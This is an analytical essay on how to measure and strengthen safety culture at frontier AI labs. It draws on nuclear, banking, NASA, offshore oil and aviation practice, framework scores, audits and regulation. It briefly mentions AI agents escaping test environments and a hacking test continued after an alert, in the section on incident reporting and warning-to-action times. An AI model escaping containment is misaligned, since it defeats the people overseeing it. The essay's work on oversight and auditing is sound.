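People who leave a lab over safety are not a random sample of its staff. Transformer names eight safety-minded people who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024. Four of them appear not to have signed the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, although about 95% of the company had. If the eight were a random sample of staff, the chance that at least four had not signed would be about 1 in 2,700. These people differed from their colleagues before they left, so their accounts can't show what most staff thought. They may still be right about what they saw, since people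 who worked on safety could see how the company treated it better than most employees could.

Employees who remain are also a biased sample. Many hold valuable shares, and all have careers to consider. Some stay quiet in public because they expect to have more influence in internal meetings. The nine in ten lab employees who did not sign the July letter may have disagreed with it, feared the consequences of signing, or never read it.

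Public criticism can also be a sign that a lab tolerates dissent. Shortly before his dismissal, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. The three researchers wrote in their letter, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, that they had been able to disagree openly, and that this was "part of what made OpenAI special". They had good reason to portray the company badly, so this is fairly strong evidence that it had tolerated a lot of dissent before October 2026. If a lab's staff never criticise it in public, the lab might have nothing to hide, or its staff might be more afraid to speak out.

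From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the reports that covered employees make under Senate Bill 53. The summary will combine and anonymise the reports, so readers may not be able to compare labs. If the first total is low, lab executives will probably cite it as good news, but it could also mean that employees are reluctant to report, as staff were in the hospital unit with the fewest recorded errors in Edmondson's study.

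## How can a lab's risk culture be measured and changed?

When David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, he called its culture broken. In *AI #190*, Zvi made the same claim about safety culture at the labs in general. OpenAI replies that it holds models back when necessary. Neither the critics nor the company have measured the culture they disagree about. Nuclear regulators have had similar arguments with power companies for decades, and the regulators' methods would answer some of the questions about AI labs.

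### How nuclear inspectors assess culture

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, and only a thin inner lining still held back the cooling water. The plant had good official ratings at the time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had wanted it to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but had agreed to let it run until mid-February.

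The NRC now looks for signs of a weak culture during ordinary inspections. If a plant performs very poorly, its owner must hire outsiders to assess the culture, and NRC inspectors then check the result themselves. Assessors combine several methods, all of which could work at a lab.

| Method | At a nuclear plant | At an AI lab | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Staff say anonymously whether they would feel free to report a problem | The same questions go to researchers, product staff and contractors | People may give the answer their managers want |
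| Interviews and focus groups | Assessors talk to staff without their bosses present | Assessors ask people who worked on a launch what worried them and whom they told | Colleagues may guess who said what |
| Observation | Assessors watch shift handovers, planning meetings and the control room | Assessors sit in on launch reviews and on-call shifts | People behave better when someone is watching |
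| Document review | Assessors follow a sample of fault reports from first entry to repair | Assessors follow a sample of alerts and objections to a decision | Nobody may have written the problem down |

The International Atomic Energy Agency advises assessors to analyse the results of each method separately before comparing them. Disagreements between methods can be informative. Suppose 90% of staff say in a survey that managers act on reports, but the fault log shows that managers closed the same complaint three times without a repair. The assessors would then know to ask why staff were satisfied with how managers handled reports.

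Watching people work can also show whether an improvement plan is changing anything in practice. The lead inspector at Pilgrim, a struggling plant in Massachusetts, saw how staff were carrying out the owner's recovery plan. The inspector described "a safety culture problem that a bunch of talking probably won't fix" in an internal email, which the NRC accidentally sent to a campaigner in 2016.

The evidence that these assessments predict safety is modest. In 2014 Stephanie Morrow and colleagues compared survey answers from nearly 2,900 workers at 63 American nuclear sites with the sites' safety records. Sites with more favourable answers tended to have better records at the time, but the link with later performance was less certain. A lab should therefore expect to find teams that are afraid to speak up by using a survey, but not to predict an accident.

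### What the labs' documents promise

The nearest thing to a culture score for AI companies comes from their own policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria. The overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Three of the criteria concern culture:

- **Tone from the top:** the company makes clear in its framework that it is strongly committed to managing risk.
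- **Risk culture:** the company promises to build a strong risk culture, or lists things that contribute to one, such as training and safety drills.
- **Speak-up culture:** the company sets out how staff can report breaches and commits to encouraging them to do so.

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for promising regular safety drills, interviews with engineers about early signs of danger, and attention to risk in daily work. Anthropic got 50% for promising regular security training. xAI also got 50%, partly because it said it might survey employees about future developments in AI, though such a survey would reveal little about its culture.

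Scores for speaking up varied more. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, each got 90%, while OpenAI got 25% because it mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise to protect people from retaliation. SaferAI, which produced the study, had helped write G42's framework and disclosed this conflict of interest.

Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks because these are formal, continuing commitments, and because some companies publish far more research than others. As a result, a careful company with a short policy can score worse than a careless one with a long policy. xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety report despite having promised in its framework to share test results. The criteria also reward a company for promising a process regardless of its quality, so a safety drill that everybody ignores would earn the same credit as a useful one.

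This makes NVIDIA's high score hard to interpret. Stelling and colleagues don't count it among the five leading developers, and they suggest that companies outside that group may face less pressure to keep their promises. If so, those companies could easily publish ambitious policies.

The scores are more useful for showing what outsiders could hold a company to. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks, although it is not yet clear what would count as a violation. The threat of a fine gives companies a reason both to keep their promises and to make fewer of them. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places in its framework and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, though its reasons are unknown.

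### What an expert panel concluded

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The table compares the experts' grades for governance and accountability with Stelling and colleagues' scores for risk governance, which include the three culture criteria.

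| Lab | Score for its framework | Panel's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B |
| OpenAI | 35% | C |
| xAI | 16% | F |
| Meta | 15% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C− |

The two assessments agree on the top two labs but rank the other three in opposite order. The panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so the company's written commitments barely raised its grade. It thought Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy but undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Google DeepMind wrote little about governance in its framework but did better when the panel could consider other evidence.

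The panel's grades also have weaknesses. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, the experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and companies' questionnaire answers are not independent evidence. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so OpenAI's C grade does not reflect the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also drew criticism in this edition for weakening earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that voluntary safety commitments had begun to erode before governments had replaced them.

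Neither project surveyed staff, and no frontier lab appears to have published an anonymous staff survey on safety. Outsiders instead hear from people who sign letters, resign or talk to journalists.

### An independent risk function

Banks divide responsibility for risk into three lines. The people who run a business own its risks, a separate risk department challenges them, and internal auditors check that both are doing their jobs. The risk department is useful only if its head can disagree with the people running the business without losing pay or promotion.

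Some evidence suggests that this works. In 2013 Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli reported that large American banks with stronger and more independent risk departments before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. But cautious banks may be more willing to hire strong risk officers, so the departments may not explain all of the difference.

Few AI companies describe anything similar. In Stelling and colleagues' study of twelve companies, only Anthropic scored above 25% for having an executive risk officer, and it was unclear whether that officer was meant to make decisions or challenge them. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit. These practices are familiar in other industries, so the labs could adopt them without waiting for new research. A company that combined the best governance commitments already made by any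 of the twelve would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". The newspaper did not withdraw its report. Constantin (2026) had reported the story as fact in *OpenAI preparedness team* and later admitted that she should have asked OpenAI for comment first.

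Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate subjects. Constantin originally objected that no single team had the whole picture any longer. This matters because the warnings before the Hugging Face breach seem to have got lost between specialist teams. But experts who work close to a danger may notice it sooner than a central department would, and Jain could combine their findings if she has enough staff and authority. OpenAI has not said how much of either she has.

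The reorganisation may also have changed less than the headlines implied, since OpenAI's framework had already scored zero for a central risk function in the 2025 study. The loss of experienced people is more worrying. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Johannes Heidecke, a safety leader, had recently left.

A risk function can easily fail because its advice isn't binding. The Future of Life Institute's panel recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. That would make the group much stronger, but executives who wanted quicker answers could still appoint members likely to give them.

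### NASA's attempt at independence

NASA tried to solve this problem after the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. The accident board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for safety requirements and decide every request for an exception to them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board had the Navy's SUBSAFE programme in mind.

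In 2005 NASA gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated parts of it to named experts. Shuttle managers could no longer waive a technical requirement themselves, as Lawrence Mulloy had waived the launch constraint on Challenger's O-rings.

By 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, had replaced this arrangement with one that relied on the engineering departments at NASA's field centres. These engineers could still formally object and appeal over the heads of programme managers, but the new system was less like the separate organisation that the board had recommended.

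In June 2006 NASA met to decide whether to launch the shuttle Discovery. Foam had come off the fuel tank on the previous flight, and engineers were still worried about one part of the tank. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded that they opposed launching. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that waiting would put more pressure on the schedule later. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, partly because they thought the danger was mainly to the vehicle. Discovery flew safely in July.

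This was a big improvement on the night before Challenger. The objection reached the person in charge with the objectors' names attached, and he explained publicly why he disagreed. But neither official could stop the launch. Griffin cited the schedule as one reason to go ahead, and the safe landing does not show that his decision was right.

The shuttle flew 22 more missions after the Columbia accident without losing a crew. At the programme's overall loss rate of one in 67.5 missions, a run that long had a 72% chance of happening even without the reforms, so it is weak evidence that they worked.

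Old habits returned in NASA's spacewalk programme. In July 2013, ten years after the Columbia accident, water leaked into astronaut Luca Parmitano's helmet during a spacewalk and nearly drowned him. Water had also appeared in his helmet a week earlier, but the team had blamed a drink bag without investigating further. NASA's investigators found that people had come to regard small amounts of water in a helmet as normal. The agency had formal channels for dissent by then, but they could not help when nobody thought there was anything to object to.

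Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT had warned of such a decline in 2005, when they simulated how the new authority might develop. The authority worked in most runs, but in some, early success made safety seem less urgent. The authority then lost resources and influence, and risk rose again. A lab that sets up an independent risk function should expect the same pressure after a year or two without a serious incident. It could prepare by fixing the function's budget for several years and requiring the board to approve any cut.

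### Safety cases

A safety case reverses the burden of proof by requiring the people who want to go ahead to show that the system is safe enough. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Many engineers credit the rules with making the industry safer, but equipment and other regulations changed at the same time, so the effect of safety cases is hard to isolate.

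A safety case can also hide a danger. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was only about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called the document "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who produced it had missed the fault that probably caused the fire, and they had left many other hazards unresolved. Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about 30 years.

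The Nimrod's safety case was written by people who already believed the aircraft was safe. The same could easily happen at a lab, because the people who understand a model best have usually spent months building it. Since November 2026 OpenAI has required approved safety cases for tasks in which its models act as agents. The company could reduce this risk by paying a separate team to find the best argument against each case and giving that team enough time. If the same executive sets both teams' deadlines, though, the reviewers may get only a few days to examine a case that took months to write.

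### Evaluators inside the lab

Outside evaluators can notice problems that staff have stopped seeing, and they don't depend on the lab's managers for promotion. The NRC usually keeps two or more resident inspectors at every American nuclear site. They can walk around the plant and attend meetings without an invitation, and the NRC reassigns them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. Even so, Davis-Besse had resident inspectors while acid was corroding its reactor.

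AI evaluators have much less independence. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning and to a version without some of the usual safeguards, which is more than most outsiders get. But METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, but its lawyers could have done that without the communications team. None of the twelve companies in the 2025 framework study promised to let outside evaluators write their findings without interference.

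Access to a model also reveals little about the organisation that runs it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models. An evaluator could run many such tests without learning why on-call staff let a dangerous experiment continue.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine the whole company. They would read governance records, check how the company allocates computing power and interview staff. They would assess slow-changing matters such as safety culture periodically, with extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Their conclusions would expire when the facts behind them changed.

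Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The researchers recommend that the leading labs soon move to the second level, where auditors have more access to private information and rely less on the company's word. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice.

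Payment is a weak point in any such scheme, as it is in Anthropic's contract with Accenture. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and labs. They also want a public body to oversee the auditors. Funding audits through a levy on all the labs, and having an independent board choose each auditor, would go further because no lab could then dismiss its own inspectors.

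### Incident reports and visits from rivals

When a lab reports its near misses, other labs can learn from them before similar failures cause harm. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But staff at several labs could see the same kind of minor escape from a test environment, and none of the labs would have to report it. Labs also have a reason to keep quiet, because the most honest company would appear to have the most problems.

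The American nuclear industry found a partial solution after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other companies, regularly inspect and rate every plant. INPO keeps the ratings confidential but lets chief executives see how their plants compare, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. In 1988, after operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had slept on duty, INPO's criticism of the plant's owner helped push out two of the company's top executives.

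Unplanned automatic reactor shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO deserves only some of the credit, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. Power companies accepted INPO because they thought another accident at any plant could end the industry. Anthropic told investors something similar about AI before its share offering.

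Visits from rivals would be awkward for AI labs, because their methods are worth far more to competitors than a power station's are. Labs might still allow visits on narrow subjects, such as how well a test environment keeps agents off the internet. Zvi notes in *AI #189* that a philanthropic fund has offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for helping labs inspect one another. If such inspections failed, it would likely be because companies agreed to go easy on each other, which confidentiality would make hard to detect.

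### Recruits and bonuses

Robinson wanted labs to hire people with experience of aviation and nuclear power. Uber tried something close to this after one of its self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona, in March 2018. Federal investigators found that Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan, and blamed the crash partly on its poor safety culture. Uber hired Nat Beuse, a former federal official who had been in charge of vehicle safety research, and began to introduce a safety management system of the kind airlines use.

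Uber's case shows that a technology company can bring in such people quickly after a fatal accident, but Uber sold the unit in December 2020, so we can't tell from it how much they helped. Someone from a nuclear plant will know how to run an incident review but may take months to understand how a model is trained. A lab will gain little if it gives the newcomer a title but no power to delay anything. Several experienced people in the teams that run risky tests would probably achieve more than one famous hire.

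Companies can also pay executives for safety. In 2024, after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, Boeing made safety and quality count for 60% of the annual bonus score in its airliner division. But executives may pursue whatever the company measures rather than safety itself. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon rig, paid safety bonuses for 2010, the year the rig exploded. The company told shareholders that, by its usual injury statistics, it had just had "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". The executives gave the bonuses to a fund for victims' families after a public outcry.

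Safety bonuses may also be too small to matter at a lab. Suppose an executive owns $50 million of shares and a launch would raise the share price by 4%, adding $2 million to their value. A $250,000 safety bonus would hardly make up for delaying the launch. The lab could instead cancel some unvested shares if an audit found that the executive had ignored a warning. The executive would then lose shares even if no harm followed and the share price never fell.

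### What outsiders require

The European Union addresses culture directly in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter agree to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code lists possible signs of one:

- Leaders explain the safety framework to staff.
- People can challenge decisions about risk.
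- Pay and other incentives discourage excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do it.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.

These are only examples, so a company could claim a healthy culture without running a survey. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. European officials gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026. They would find it hard to punish a company for a bad culture alone, but they could ask to see its survey results, and a company with none would have to explain why.

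American states have so far relied more on disclosure. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, creates a state office to oversee large developers. Its officials could learn a lot by comparing companies' incident reports, though they would depend on what the companies choose to record.

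In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that has no legal force. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to set up internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. The auditor's role could be very limited. In its 2025 framework, Anthropic promised roughly annual outside reviews, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. The reviews would not assess whether those procedures had improved safety.

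### A feasible way to measure it

A lab could start with a short, anonymous quarterly survey of all staff and contractors, run by an outside body. Questions about events (such as "In the past three months, did you notice a serious risk that you did not report?") would be harder to answer with a slogan than questions about attitudes. The wording should be the same across surveys and labs so that results can be compared.

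The lab should publish the response rate too. If 60% of staff reply and 90% of those say they feel free to raise concerns, the true share among all staff could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. Results from small teams are also noisy. With 200 replies each time, a fall from 80% to 70% would be unlikely by chance, but with 20 replies the same fall would mean two people had changed their minds. Managers' bonuses should not depend on the score, since that would give them a reason to pressure staff.

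The second record would cover overruled objections. For each release and each dangerous test, the lab would write down who objected, what evidence they had, who overruled them and why. Auditors would then interview people from a random sample of meetings to find unrecorded objections, and return a year later to see who had been right. Overruling people is often reasonable, but if 30 objections passed without stopping or delaying any work, that would suggest that objecting was a formality. If each objection had even a 10% chance of stopping or delaying the work, such a run would happen only about 4% of the time.

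The third measure is the time from warning to action. It runs from when a person or monitoring tool first detects a problem until someone with authority halts the work or records a reason to continue. After the alert of 27 June 2026, OpenAI took 22 days to begin stopping its hacking tests. On-call staff had decided the same day that the tests could continue, so auditors would also have to check whether the person who made such a decision had the authority and information to make it.

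Labs should report their slowest responses to warnings as well as the median. If staff deal with nine warnings in an hour each and the tenth takes 22 days, the median is still an hour. Auditors would also need to search internal messages to find out when someone first raised a warning, which OpenAI's current evaluators cannot do. Because real emergencies are rare, auditors could occasionally plant a realistic false warning, with the board's permission, and measure how long it takes to reach someone who can stop the work.

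These measures are most useful together. A fall in recorded objections could mean that staff have less to worry about or that they have stopped speaking up. If the survey shows more people keeping serious risks to themselves over the same months, the second explanation is much more likely. The board should then find out which teams have stopped speaking up before it approves their next launch.
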